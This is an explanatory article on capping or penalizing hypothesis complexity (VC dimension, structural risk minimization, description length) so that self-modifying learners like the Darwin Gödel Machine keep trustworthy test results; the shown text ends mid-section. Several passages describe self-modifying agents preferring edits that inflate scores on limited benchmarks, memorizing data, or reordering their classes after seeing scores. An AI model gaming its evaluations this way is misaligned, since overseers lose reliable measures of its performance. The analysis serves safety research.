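# Limiting hypothesis complexity as a safety constraint on open-ended learners

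## What would be limited, and what the limit is for

In machine learning, a hypothesis is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and a learning system picks one from the set of rules it can represent. Limiting hypothesis complexity means restricting how rich that set can be. Researchers have studied such limits since the 1960s, because a learner that chooses from too rich a set can match its data by luck and then fail on new cases. This matters for AI safety because some AI systems now rewrite parts of their own programs, which can enlarge the set of rules they choose from. Limiting that growth would help people keep trusting the system's test results. Whether it would also make the system weaker, easier to understand or better behaved is a separate question.

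### Open-ended learners and the Darwin Gödel Machine

An open-ended learner is a system that keeps producing and learning new things with no fixed end point. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition, and Zhu and Van Roy (2026) write in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that no coherent one exists. They discuss a 2024 proposal by Hughes and colleagues, under which an observer must find the system's successive products both novel (later ones are harder to predict than current ones) and learnable (current ones help to predict later ones). They object that a system could meet both conditions without ever getting better at anything. Their own definition is based on how much information about an environment an agent needs to reach a given level of reward. They call the environment open-ended if some agent can keep increasing that amount at a steady rate. They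 prove that no environment with a finite set of actions is open-ended in this sense, which suggests that limiting a learner might sacrifice open-endedness. The theorem concerns actions rather than hypotheses, but a fixed limit on hypothesis complexity is plainly in tension with endless learning.

Open-ended learners often work by self-modification, meaning any change they make to their own weights, code, memory, tools, architecture or rules for accepting changes. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a modern agent as a foundation model (a large pretrained network, such as a language model) plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. A self-modification can alter either part.

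The Darwin Gödel Machine alters its scaffold. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took the name from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for most realistic changes, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts from one coding agent, a Python program that gives a language model two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. Each iteration then runs as follows:

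1. The system draws a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers have better odds, and so do agents with few working offspring, but almost every agent keeps some chance.
2. A separate model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which yields a child.
4. The child attempts a set of benchmark tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

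The agents can rewrite their tools, prompts and workflow, but not the language model's weights, the way the archive works or the rule for choosing parents. They can still make an enormous range of changes, since Python can express any computation.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks used, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real problems in Python repositories. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included finer-grained file editing and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. The agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the comparisons between versions matter more than the absolute scores. Without the archive, each agent built only on the latest one, and the SWE-bench score reached 23.0%. It reached 39.0% when the original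 agent did all the editing. One full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

The gains carried over unevenly to other settings. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved scaffold solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original scaffold. On Polyglot, the gain after a change of model was little more than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues interpret both results as evidence of general improvement, but the Polyglot figures support this only weakly.

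Later systems let a learner edit more. Live-SWE-Agent, one of the successors listed in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, changes its own tools while working on a problem. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces the modifications.

### True risk and measured risk

A hypothesis class is the set of input-output rules that a learner can represent and choose among. von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, set out the standard way to score a rule h from such a class. A loss function assigns a cost to each answer, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The true risk R(h) is the expected loss on a new case from the same source as the data. The empirical risk is the average loss on the sample in hand:

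R̂(h) = (1/m) × (sum of the losses on the m sample cases)

Nobody can compute the true risk, R(h), directly, because the source of the data is unknown. The generalization gap, R(h) − R̂(h), measures how far the risk on the training sample, R̂(h), is below the true risk.

The Polyglot experiment roughly illustrates such a gap. During the search, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on at most 50 tasks, and the best agent solved 38.0% of them. The same agent solved 30.7% of the full benchmark. If the full benchmark stands in for the source, the error measured on the small set was about seven points too low. The starting agent, which the search had not selected, scored 14.0% on the small set and 14.2% on the full one. A single comparison is not enough to establish the cause, but this pattern is expected when a search keeps whatever does best on a few tasks.

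A rule can have a small gap between its error on the sample and its error afterwards and still be useless. If half the right answers are "no", a rule that always answers "yes" will be wrong about half the time, both on the sample and afterwards.

### Capacity and the VC dimension

Capacity measures how rich a hypothesis class is. The classical measure for yes-or-no rules is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can shatter. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them "yes" or "no", some rule in the class produces exactly that labelling (Sutherland, 2025, *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*). Finding one shattered set of size *d* proves that the VC dimension is at least *d*, but proving that it is at most *d* requires showing that the class shatters no larger set.

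| Class of rules | Points it can shatter | Labelling that defeats it on any larger set | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line ("yes" from a cut-off upwards) | Any one point | Two points: lower "yes", higher "no" | 1 |
| Intervals on a line ("yes" inside) | Any two points | Three points: outer two "yes", middle one "no" | 2 |
| Half-planes ("yes" on one side of a straight line) | Any three points not in a row | Four points at the corners of a quadrilateral: opposite corners alike. If one point lies inside the triangle of the others, that point differs | 3 |
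| Signs of polynomials of degree at most d on a line ("yes" where the value is not negative) | Any d + 1 points | d + 2 points with alternating labels | d + 1 |

The polynomial case follows from school algebra. For any d + 1 distinct points on a line and any values assigned to them, some polynomial of degree at most d takes those values, so every labelling of the points is possible. Alternating labels on d + 2 points would require d + 1 roots, but a polynomial of degree d has at most d.

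This last class also gives the simplest model of a learner that expands its own hypothesis class. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a learner that classifies points by the sign of a polynomial and may raise the degree by one whenever doing so improves its score on the data it has. Each step adds one to the VC dimension. If the learner only changes how it fits the coefficients, the class stays the same. Wang and colleagues compare the growing polynomial to a coding agent that adds templates, retrieval memories or a planner because each addition helps on a visible test suite.

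The number of adjustable parameters tracks capacity in the polynomial example, but not in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the standard counterexample, the rules that classify a number x by the sign of sin(ax). These rules have one parameter, a, but their VC dimension is infinite, because some value of a will match any given labelling of suitably placed points, however many there are.

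### Luck, and what a guarantee covers

A perfect score on a sample is weaker evidence for a rule when the learner has searched more rules to find it. A rule that is wrong on 10% of cases has a 0.9^100 chance, or about one in 38,000, of getting 100 independent cases all right. A perfect score would therefore be strong evidence for a rule chosen before anyone saw the data. But if a learner searches a million different rules that are each wrong on 10% of cases, about 27 should get perfect scores by luck, and nothing in the sample distinguishes them from a rule that is always right.

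Counting rules in this way does not work when the class is infinite, as even the class of thresholds is. The theory instead uses the number of different labellings that the class can produce on the sample. This number can double with each added point until the sample size reaches the VC dimension. After that, as Zhao explains, it can grow only polynomially, so a bad rule is unlikely to fit a large enough sample by luck.

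"Probably approximately correct" learning, or PAC learning, turns this into a guarantee. Someone chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. A class is PAC learnable if some learning method, given enough independent cases, returns a rule whose true risk is within ε of the best in the class ("approximately") with probability at least 1 − δ ("probably"). The number of cases required may depend on ε, δ and the class, but not on the source of the data, so the guarantee is called distribution-free. The guarantee holds even if every rule in the class is poor, but the returned rule will then be poor too.

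A class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. A class of infinite VC dimension can shatter sets of any size. On a large shattered set, every labelling of the unseen points is consistent with the labels already seen, so no method can reliably do better than guessing. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes the finite case as a "wysiwyg" (what you see is what you get) guarantee, meaning that with enough data, measured error is a good indication of true risk for every rule in the class at once. The exact error bounds matter for choosing the form of a limit.

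### Three purposes of a limit

The purpose of this mathematics is to make measured performance trustworthy. Wang and colleagues apply it to self-modifying systems and prove that the distribution-free guarantee survives self-modification if and only if there is a finite bound on the capacity of everything the system could come to use. They describe a danger that can arise without malice or malfunction, in which an agent has good reason to prefer an edit that raises its score on limited evidence but also enlarges its hypothesis class beyond what that evidence can support.

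A second possible purpose is to limit capability, meaning what the system can get done. An extreme limit would do this, since a system that can only represent a threshold on a line cannot write software. In less extreme cases, expressiveness (the range of rules a system could represent) does not determine capability. The Darwin Gödel Machine could write any Python program at both its first iteration and its eightieth, yet its success rate on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50% in between. The sine rules are endlessly expressive but have almost no practical use. The two purposes also conflict over where to set the limit. A cap meant to keep test results trustworthy can rise as data accumulate, because more data support a richer class of rules, whereas a cap meant to keep a system weak would have to stay fixed.

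The remaining purpose of a limit is to keep the system simple enough for people to inspect. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce "increasingly complex and uninterpretable internal logic", and they keep a traceable record of every change for review. VC dimension is a poor guide to readability because it measures a class of rules, not the particular rule someone has to read. A class containing a single fixed rule has VC dimension zero, even if that rule is a neural network with a billion weights that nobody understands. The sine rule fits on one line, yet its class has infinite VC dimension. Keeping systems readable requires a different measure, such as the length or structure of the code.

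None of these purposes involves changing the system's goals. Wang and colleagues treat the utility that drives an agent's choices as separate from its true risk, and a capacity limit constrains neither the utility nor what the loss function rewards. For example, if a class of half-plane rules contains one that approves safe requests and refuses dangerous ones, it also contains an equally simple rule that does the reverse. Which one the learner learns depends on what it is trained or built to pursue.

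The classical results thus cover only whether measured performance can be trusted, and they assume conditions that an open-ended learner can easily break. The cases must be independent draws from a source that does not change. von Luxburg and Schölkopf give drug discovery as an example where independence fails, because chemists pick by hand which compounds to test. Independence also fails when a learner picks its own next problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided part of this problem by using fixed benchmarks, but Zhang and colleagues propose letting the tasks evolve together with the agent. True risk is defined over new cases from the same source, and in such a system "the same source" would no longer have a clear meaning.

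## Choosing between a fixed cap and a complexity penalty

A fixed cap rules out every hypothesis class above a certain capacity. A complexity penalty leaves richer classes available but adds a penalty term to the learner's measured error when it uses them. If cases come independently from one unchanging source, as the classical results assume, theory mostly favours the penalty, because the capacity a learner can safely use depends on how much data it has.

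### The uniform convergence bound

For a single rule chosen in advance, empirical risk approaches true risk as the sample grows. A learner chooses its rule after seeing the sample, so its score is trustworthy only under the stronger "what you see is what you get" condition, called uniform convergence: on a large enough sample, the empirical risks of all the rules in the class are probably close to their true risks at the same time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, show how large the gap can be when the VC dimension is finite. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in a class of VC dimension d satisfies

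|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ C × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / m)

- m is the number of cases. Because it sits under a square root, halving the gap takes four times as much data.
- d is the capacity of the class. A class with ten times the VC dimension needs roughly ten times the data for the same gap.
- δ is the chance of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the bound fails. Extra confidence is cheap: going from δ = 5% to δ = 0.1% costs about as much as four extra units of VC dimension.
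- C is a constant that depends on neither the class nor the source. The theorem establishes that such a constant exists, but not its value.

The unknown constant makes it hard to turn the bound into a number. For a class of VC dimension 6, a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a constant of 1 would mean about 900 cases. The short proof in *Understanding Machine Learning* has explicit constants that would require millions, though the book also contains a tighter analysis. The bound must also hold for the worst possible source, and most real sources produce smaller gaps. The bound is therefore a better guide to how the gap changes with capacity and data than to its size.

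No learning method can remove the dependence on capacity. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that if a class shatters a set of 2m points, then for any learner that sees only m cases, there is a source on which the learner does badly even though the class contains a perfect rule. With probability at least 1/7, the learner's rule will be wrong on at least one case in eight from that source.

The true risk of the rule a learner chooses is the sum of the approximation error, which is the risk of the best rule in the class, and the estimation error, which is how much the chosen rule's risk exceeds that. Lowering a cap on complexity reduces the bound on estimation error but tends to raise approximation error, since a smaller class may contain no good rule. With a fixed cap, someone has to choose this tradeoff before seeing the data.

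### Structural risk minimization

Structural risk minimization, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, lets the data settle the balance without giving up the guarantee. It works as follows:

1. Before seeing any data, someone arranges the hypothesis classes in a nested sequence, each containing the one before and each with a finite VC dimension. Polynomial rules of degree at most 1, 2, 3 and so on form such a sequence.
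2. Also before seeing any data, they give each class a weight w, with the weights adding up to at most 1. A class with weight w receives the share wδ of the permitted failure probability.
3. Once the sample is in, each class gets a penalty of C × √((d + ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / m), where d is its VC dimension.
4. The learner finds the rule with the lowest empirical risk in each class, adds the penalty of that class, and keeps the rule with the smallest total.

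The bound for a class fails with probability at most wδ, so the probability that at least one bound fails is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every total is therefore an upper bound on the true risk of its rule. The learner picks the rule with the lowest total.

The guarantee depends on fixing the sequence of classes and their weights before the data arrive. Otherwise, the learner could find a rule that happens to fit the sample perfectly, put it in its own class with a large weight, and incur almost no complexity penalty. A self-modifying system could do this if it were able to reorder its classes after seeing its scores.

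For example, suppose one class contains polynomial rules on a line of degree at most 5 and has VC dimension 6, while a larger class allows degrees up to 50 and has VC dimension 51. Each class has weight 1/2, the constant is 1 and δ is 0.05. The best rule has a training error of 0.12 in the smaller class and 0.09 in the larger one.

| Training cases | Degree at most 5 | Degree at most 50 | Chosen class |
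|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.12 + 0.031 = 0.151 | 0.09 + 0.074 = 0.164 | Small |
| 1,000,000 | 0.12 + 0.003 = 0.123 | 0.09 + 0.007 = 0.097 | Large |

If the training errors stay the same, the choice switches to the degree-50 rule at about 20,400 cases. With 10,000 cases, a permanent cap at VC dimension 6 would do slightly better, giving a total of 0.150, because it would avoid the added term for keeping a second class available. With a million cases, the same cap would hold the learner at 0.123 when 0.097 was available. With a permanent cap at 51 and no penalty, the learner would choose the degree-50 rule from the start and have a weaker guarantee on the smaller sample.

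A penalty also acts as a cap. The 2026 part of *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* points out that, at any given sample size, classes beyond some point in the sequence cannot be chosen, because no improvement in fit could make up for their penalty. Suppose a third class in the example had about the same weight and a training error of zero. With 10,000 cases, the degree-5 rule would still be chosen over it if its VC dimension were above about 224. With a million cases, the comparison would be with the degree-50 rule, and the limit would be about 9,500. A cap and a penalty therefore differ less in practice than they first appear to. The penalty's limit rises with the evidence, and the penalty also discourages needless complexity below that limit.

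### Learning from a class of infinite capacity

The class of all polynomial rules, with no limit on degree, has infinite VC dimension and so is not PAC learnable. Structural risk minimization can still learn it in a weaker sense, called non-uniform learning. The number of cases required may then depend on which rule the learner has to match, as well as on the tolerance and the failure probability, but not on the source of the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that a class of yes-or-no rules is learnable in this sense if and only if it is a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension, meaning that those classes can be listed as a first, a second and so on.

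Polynomial rules, grouped by degree, meet this condition. So do all the yes-or-no rules that a programming language can express, because every program is a finite string of characters and all such strings can be listed. Each program then forms its own class, with VC dimension zero. The theorem therefore applies even to agents that rewrite their own code, at least when the task is to give yes-or-no answers.

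This generality adds little to the penalty. If the class in position n has weight w = 6/(π²n²), the infinitely many weights add up to 1, and the term ln(1/w) is about 8 for the 51st class and 14 for the thousandth. If each class has a VC dimension equal to its position, these are minor additions to capacities of 51 and 1,000.

The greater drawback of a complexity penalty is that nobody knows in advance how much data will be enough, because that depends on which rule turns out to be best. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David write that, for deciding how many cases to collect, "PAC learning is the only useful definition of learnability". A supervisor can check the current bound at any time, but cannot promise that it will reach a given tolerance after a given number of cases.

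Weaker guarantees, such as consistency, are of little use. A method is consistent if it eventually comes close to the best rule, after a number of cases that may also depend on the unknown source. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a method, Memorize, that stores every case it has seen and gives a default answer to anything new. It is consistent whenever the possible inputs can be listed, even though it never generalizes. Even non-uniform learning cannot handle the class of all yes-or-no rules on an infinite set of inputs, because that class is not a countable union of the required kind.

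### Penalizing description length

When every program is its own class, the weights matter but the VC dimensions don't. Description length, the number of bits needed to write a program in a code fixed in advance, provides a convenient set of weights. The code must be prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another. A program with a codeword of L bits gets the weight 1/2^L.

These weights never add up to more than 1. To see why, imagine tossing a fair coin, writing 0 or 1 each time, until the results spell out a codeword. The chance of ending on a particular codeword of L bits is 1/2^L, and the chances of all the possible endings cannot exceed 1. Combining the weights with the standard bound for a single rule gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every rule at once,

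R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((L × ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2m))

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.19. It would be 0.014 for a single rule fixed in advance, because the length of the rule's description would not count. This bound contains no unknown constant, so anyone can calculate it. *Understanding Machine Learning* suggests compressing a program with a standard tool such as gzip and counting the bits of the result.

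A program of realistic size, one that compresses to 10 kilobytes, would need about 2.8 million cases to bring the added term down to 0.1. The Darwin Gödel Machine scored agents on at most 50 tasks in its search on the Polyglot exercises. With 50 cases, the added term exceeds 1 for any description longer than about 139 bits, or roughly 17 characters of uncompressed code. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound then provides no information, even if the description covers only the agent's edits to the original program.

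Description length also depends on the code. Someone could design a code that describes a favourite rule in 3 bits and its rival in 100,000. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that short rules have no inherent advantage in generalizing. The guarantee comes from committing to a code before seeing the data, which is a partial commitment to the rules that code describes briefly.

Self-modifying systems can easily break this commitment, because an agent that adds a function to its library shortens every later program that uses it. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, propose a test for whether such an addition is worthwhile. The bits needed to define the new element, plus the lengths of the solutions that use it, must total less than the lengths of the solutions without it. The addition must also let the search solve some tasks it previously failed on. A 200-bit function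 that saves 30 bits per solution meets the first condition at the seventh task. The same accounting can keep the bound valid if the description includes, in the original code, any function the agent wrote after seeing the data.

### AIC, BIC and held-out data

Statisticians often use other penalties, such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Both measure how probable the fitted model makes the data and add a penalty for each adjustable parameter. On the usual scale, AIC adds 2 per parameter and BIC adds ln m, where m is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases, ln m is about 9.2, so BIC tends to choose smaller models. The standard justifications for both criteria rely on large-sample approximations, whereas structural risk minimization has a guarantee at every sample size. Counting parameters would also make the sine rules look very simple,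 despite their infinite VC dimension.

Hold-out selection needs no complexity measure. The learner uses the training data to find the best rule in each class, then compares those rules on separate data. For N candidates and m held-out cases, all the measured errors are within √(ln(2N/δ) / (2m)) of the true errors with probability at least 1 − δ. With two candidates, 1,000 held-out cases and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.047, however complex the classes are. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* accepts that this procedure may be preferable in practice when data are plentiful.

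Hold-out selection gives a better guarantee than any limit on capacity, with less effort. But the calculation behind that guarantee assumes that the held-out cases played no part in producing the candidates. A learner that revises itself after every score on the same cases violates that assumption.

### Is there a good reason to prefer simplicity?

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argues in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, whose first part appeared in 2024, that a preference for simplicity, such as a complexity penalty, can be justified without assuming that the world is simple. Suppose someone wants a method that will probably find nearly the best rule in whatever class expresses their knowledge of the problem. Such a method exists only if the class has finite VC dimension, and the guarantee becomes stronger as the VC dimension falls. They therefore have a reason to express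 their knowledge in as simple a class as they can.

The words "as they can" are essential because without them the advice would be to choose a class containing a single rule, which leaves nothing to learn. Smaller classes have stronger guarantees, but people often need larger ones because of what they know about the problem or admit they do not know. The argument also applies only to the size of the class, so a small class of long, convoluted rules has the same guarantee as an equally small class of short ones.

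The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that the theory gives no help in choosing the class, and that for every problem where the simpler rule is more accurate, there is another where it is less accurate. Sterkenburg accepts both points. The guarantee is relative to the chosen class, and the best rule in a badly chosen class may be poor. Sterkenburg replies that every inquiry starts from some assumptions, and that it is still worth knowing how best to proceed from them. This defence is reasonable, but a capped learner's quality still depends on the judgement of whoever chose the cap.

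The argument is weak when people know too little to justify a small class, as is common in deep learning. Sterkenburg (2026) therefore extends it to penalties. This can seem circular, because someone has to choose the order of the classes, and structural risk minimization works better if good rules come early in that order. Sterkenburg replies that the possible gain is large and the possible loss small. With 100 nested classes of VC dimensions 1 to 100, equal weights, 10,000 cases, δ = 0.05 and a constant of 1, a learner that searches the largest class without a penalty has an error term of 0.101. With the penalty, the term is 0.057 if the best rule lies in the 25th class and 0.104 if it lies only in the 100th.

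A learner whose classes are in a bad order also tends to show signs of it. If it picks a rule with a high training error from an early class, the true error is probably high too, because the gap between the two is small for early classes. If it picks a rule from far along the sequence, the order probably did not suit the problem. In either case, Sterkenburg advises reconsidering the classes. For a self-modifying learner, doing so is itself a self-modification. Because the old sample has influenced the new order, the learner needs fresh data to regain the guarantee.

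The extended argument is still relative to the chosen sequence of classes, and the theory provides no way to identify the right sequence. Sterkenburg also leaves the challenge from double descent for later work. In double descent, test error falls again as a model grows beyond the size needed to fit its training data exactly.

### Can a capped learner remain open-ended?

A fixed cap may defeat the purpose of an open-ended learner. Cao and Yang argue that open-ended innovation requires a system to enlarge the space it searches, as people did when they introduced negative numbers or entropy, rather than only search a given space well. Similarly, *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (Cisneros, 2023) includes a list of proposed requirements for open-endedness in artificial evolution, one of which is that the size and complexity of individuals should be unbounded in principle.

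Corominas-Murtra, Seoane and Solé (2016), in *Zipf's law, unbounded complexity and open-ended evolution*, measure the complexity of a system's history by the length of the shortest program that could reproduce it, then divide this by the number of time steps. By their definition, this average never falls in an open-ended process and eventually exceeds any given number. A fixed cap on description length is incompatible with this definition. If no state of the system takes more than B bits to describe, a history of t states takes at most about t × B bits, so the average cannot grow much beyond B.

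A cap on VC dimension does not have this consequence. A learner restricted to thresholds on a line always has VC dimension 1, but it could satisfy the definition by producing cut-off points with ever more random digits, which nobody would count as interesting open-endedness. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) rules out such cases by using measures that give random strings a low complexity. It proves that a computable system can sustain strong open-ended growth only if its behaviour is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can settle every question about what it will do. Strong open-endedness therefore conflicts with complete predictability, with or without a cap.

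A high cap might not matter for a very long time. There are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 bits, far more than any learner could try. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* suggests that further growth in complexity might stop being important for novelty beyond some point if the number of possible forms grows exponentially with complexity, though it says this assumption is far from proven.

A better reply to the objection is that the cap can rise with the data. Wang and colleagues allow the cap to depend on the number of cases, and the uniform convergence bound shows how fast it could rise. With a constant of 1, δ = 0.05 and a permitted gap of 0.05, the bound allows a VC dimension of at most 22 with 10,000 cases and about 2,500 with a million. The cap has no final limit, so the learner can keep enlarging its class as long as it keeps getting more data.

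A cap that rises forever gives a weaker guarantee, because the distribution-free guarantee requires a single finite limit. Wang and colleagues describe the weaker version as "a sequence of finite-sample guarantees", one for each amount of data. Making them all hold together requires dividing the failure probability among the stages, as structural risk minimization divides it among classes.

A penalty can also leave room for growth if it shrinks as data accumulate. *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (2018) argues that a fixed pressure against complexity, even an extremely weak one, will eventually prevail if the pressure towards complexity fades. Suppose, as a simple model, that the lowest error available in a class of VC dimension d is 1/√d, so that each increase in capacity helps less than the last. If the penalty is √(d/m), where m is the number of cases, the sum of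 error and penalty is smallest when d is √m, which is 100 with 10,000 cases and 1,000 with a million. If the penalty is instead fixed at 0.0005 per unit of VC dimension, the best choice of d is 100 however much data the learner has.

Cao and Yang raise another difficulty that neither a rising cap nor a shrinking penalty addresses. A new concept may become useful only in later tasks, some of which nobody could have stated without it. A learner with a penalty that weighs complexity against present error would tend to reject such a concept, because it adds complexity immediately and its benefit is not yet measurable. Tolerating some apparently useless additions would help, but each one would use up part of the capacity that the data can support.

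The reply also depends on a continuing supply of new independent cases. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) makes the related point that an isolated finite system must eventually repeat itself, so it needs outside interaction to keep innovating. A learner that returns to the same benchmark can run indefinitely without gaining new cases, and its cap should then not change. With 500 independent tasks, a constant of 1, δ = 0.05 and a permitted gap of 0.1, the cap would be a VC dimension of 2, which is that of intervals on a line.

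## Working out what the learner could become

A limit on a learner's present hypothesis class does little if a later edit can replace that class with a richer one, so the limit has to cover everything the learner could become. Wang and colleagues developed a theory for this case. Their model agent, like Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, edits itself only when it can prove from its finite evidence that the edit will immediately raise its utility. Their main theorem depends only on what the agent's rules allow it to become, so the same analysis applies to agents that test their edits instead of proving that they help.

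### Five kinds of self-modification

Wang and colleagues divide a learner into five parts, each of which it may be able to edit.

| Kind of edit | What changes | Example | Does it enlarge the hypothesis class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How the learner searches its class | A new optimizer or step size | No, unless the setting also affects what the learner can represent |
| Representational | Which rules the learner can express | A higher polynomial degree, a retrieval memory | Yes |
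| Architectural | How information flows through the learner | More layers, a planner, a tool router | Yes, if the new structure can express new rules |
| Substrate | The machine and memory the learner runs on | A move to a machine with less memory | Only if the new machine changes which rules are available |
| Metacognitive | How the learner proposes and approves edits | A stricter acceptance test | Not directly, but it determines which enlargements can happen |

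Changing the algorithm cannot give a learner a generalization guarantee if its hypothesis class has infinite VC dimension, because the lower bound on the number of training examples applies to every learning method. If the VC dimension is finite, the optimizer can change without losing the guarantee, as long as it still finds a rule with nearly the lowest training error.

Edits to the learning algorithm can affect the generalization gap even when the hypothesis class stays the same. Wang and colleagues analyse this by asking how much the learned rule would change if one training case were different. For training in small steps on randomly drawn cases, with a smooth and convex loss, the expected gap is at most C/m times the sum of the step sizes, where m is the number of cases and C depends on the problem. Taking twice as many steps of the same size therefore doubles this bound.

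Some settings that look algorithmic, such as the depth of a network or the size of a retrieval memory, change the hypothesis class, though a step-size schedule does not. For architectural edits, Wang and colleagues write down the class of rules that each architecture can express. A sequence of architectures then becomes a sequence of classes, so the results for representational edits apply unchanged.

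A substrate edit that only makes the machine faster has no effect in this theory, which counts cases and ignores running time. In practice, a faster machine could matter to an agent with a time limit on each task, because more of the programs it can write would finish in time.

A strict approval rule can keep an otherwise unlimited learner within a finite family of rules, but a metacognitive edit that loosens the approval rule can later allow everything the rule used to block.

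### The reachable family and the boundary theorem

The reachable family is the union of all the hypothesis classes that a learner could adopt through the self-modifications its rules permit. It is usually larger than the learner's starting class and smaller than the set of everything a programmer could imagine. Suppose a learner starts with polynomial rules of degree 1 and may raise the degree as far as 5. Its reachable family is the set of all polynomial rules of degree at most 5, which has VC dimension 6, even if the learner never leaves degree 1. If the degree has no limit, the reachable family has infinite VC dimension.

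The boundary theorem assumes that cases are drawn independently from one unchanging source. Under that assumption, the distribution-free guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if the reachable family has finite VC dimension.

To prove the "if" half, suppose the reachable family has VC dimension K.

1. By the uniform convergence bound, some sample size is large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error of every rule in the family is within ε/2 of its true risk. This size depends only on K, ε and δ.
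2. The learner edits itself, using the sample however it likes, and ends with some class in the family. It picks the rule with the lowest measured error in that class. The bound already covers this rule, because it covers every rule the learner could have reached.
3. The true risk of the chosen rule is at most ε/2 above its measured error. That measured error is no higher than the measured error of the best rule in the final class, which is itself at most ε/2 above the best rule's true risk. The chosen rule is therefore within ε of the best in its class.

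An edit that swaps a small class of good rules for an equally small class of bad ones therefore keeps the guarantee but makes the learner worse.

The "only if" half uses the "no free lunch" argument from *Understanding Machine Learning*. Suppose the reachable family has infinite VC dimension.

1. Choose any sample size m. Because its VC dimension is infinite, the family shatters some set of 2m points.
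2. Let the source draw these points with equal probability, and label each of them by tossing a coin. The learner sees at most m of the points, so it never sees the labels of at least half of them.
3. The labels it has seen tell it nothing about the others. It will be wrong on an unseen point half the time, which makes its average error over all the possible labellings at least 1/4.
4. At least one particular labelling must then give an expected error of 1/4 or more. Some rule in the family fits that labelling perfectly, because the family shatters the set. The learner was therefore far from the best reachable rule, and m cases were not enough.

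Since m could be any number, no sample size is enough for every source.

### Why the union matters

The first version of the theorem, which Wang and colleagues posted in October 2025, had a weaker condition that is not sufficient. It required only that each reachable class, taken separately, have a finite VC dimension.

A simple counterexample has one class for every finite list of whole numbers. Each class contains a single rule, which answers "yes" to the numbers on its list and "no" to all others. Each class has VC dimension 0, because a single rule cannot give the same point both labels. But the union of the classes can label any finite set of whole numbers in every possible way. For example, the numbers 4, 7 and 9 have eight possible labellings, and each is produced by the rule whose list contains exactly the numbers labelled "yes".

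A learner that can move between these classes can memorize its data. After seeing 100 cases, it can edit itself into the class whose list contains exactly the numbers labeled "yes". Its training error is then zero, but it answers "no" to every number it has not seen. If the source draws from a million numbers and half of them should get a "yes", the learner will be wrong on about half of new cases. It would still meet the original condition, with a limit of zero.

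The uniform convergence bound for a single class does not prevent this. It fails with probability at most δ for any one class chosen in advance, but the learner chooses its class after seeing the sample. With infinitely many classes available, almost every sample may have some class for which the bound fails.

The earlier proof avoided the problem by assuming that one reference family of limited VC dimension contained every class the agent accepted, but the theorem's condition did not imply this. In the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, Wang and colleagues include the union in the theorem and warn that bounding each class does not bound their union.

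The correction matters for agents that rewrite their own code. If we ignore randomness in the language model's output, each version of the Darwin Gödel Machine is a single rule, so it has VC dimension 0. But its agents could write any Python program, and the set of all yes-or-no rules that Python can express has infinite VC dimension. Such a system would have met the original condition, but it fails the corrected one unless something limits the programs, such as a maximum length.

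A finite number of classes does much less harm. The union of two classes of VC dimension d has VC dimension at most 2d + 1, according to *Understanding Machine Learning*. For a larger number r, the book suggests counting labellings. If d is at least 3, each class can produce at most k^d labellings of k points once k is larger than d + 1, so r classes can produce at most r × k^d. Shattering the points requires 2^k labellings, which soon exceeds r × k^d as k grows. By this count, the union of a million classes of VC dimension 10 has VC dimension at most 83, and the union of a billion has at most 95. Limiting each class can therefore work if the number of classes the learner could reach is also limited.

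### When a learner keeps raising its own capacity

Wang and colleagues also prove that some learners will raise their own capacity without end. They consider utilities such as

u = α × (1 − R̂) + β × g(d)

where R̂ is the error on the current data, d is the VC dimension of the current class, g is a function that always increases with d, and α and β are positive weights. They also assume that, from any class, some available edit raises the VC dimension by at least one and lets the learner fit all its current data.

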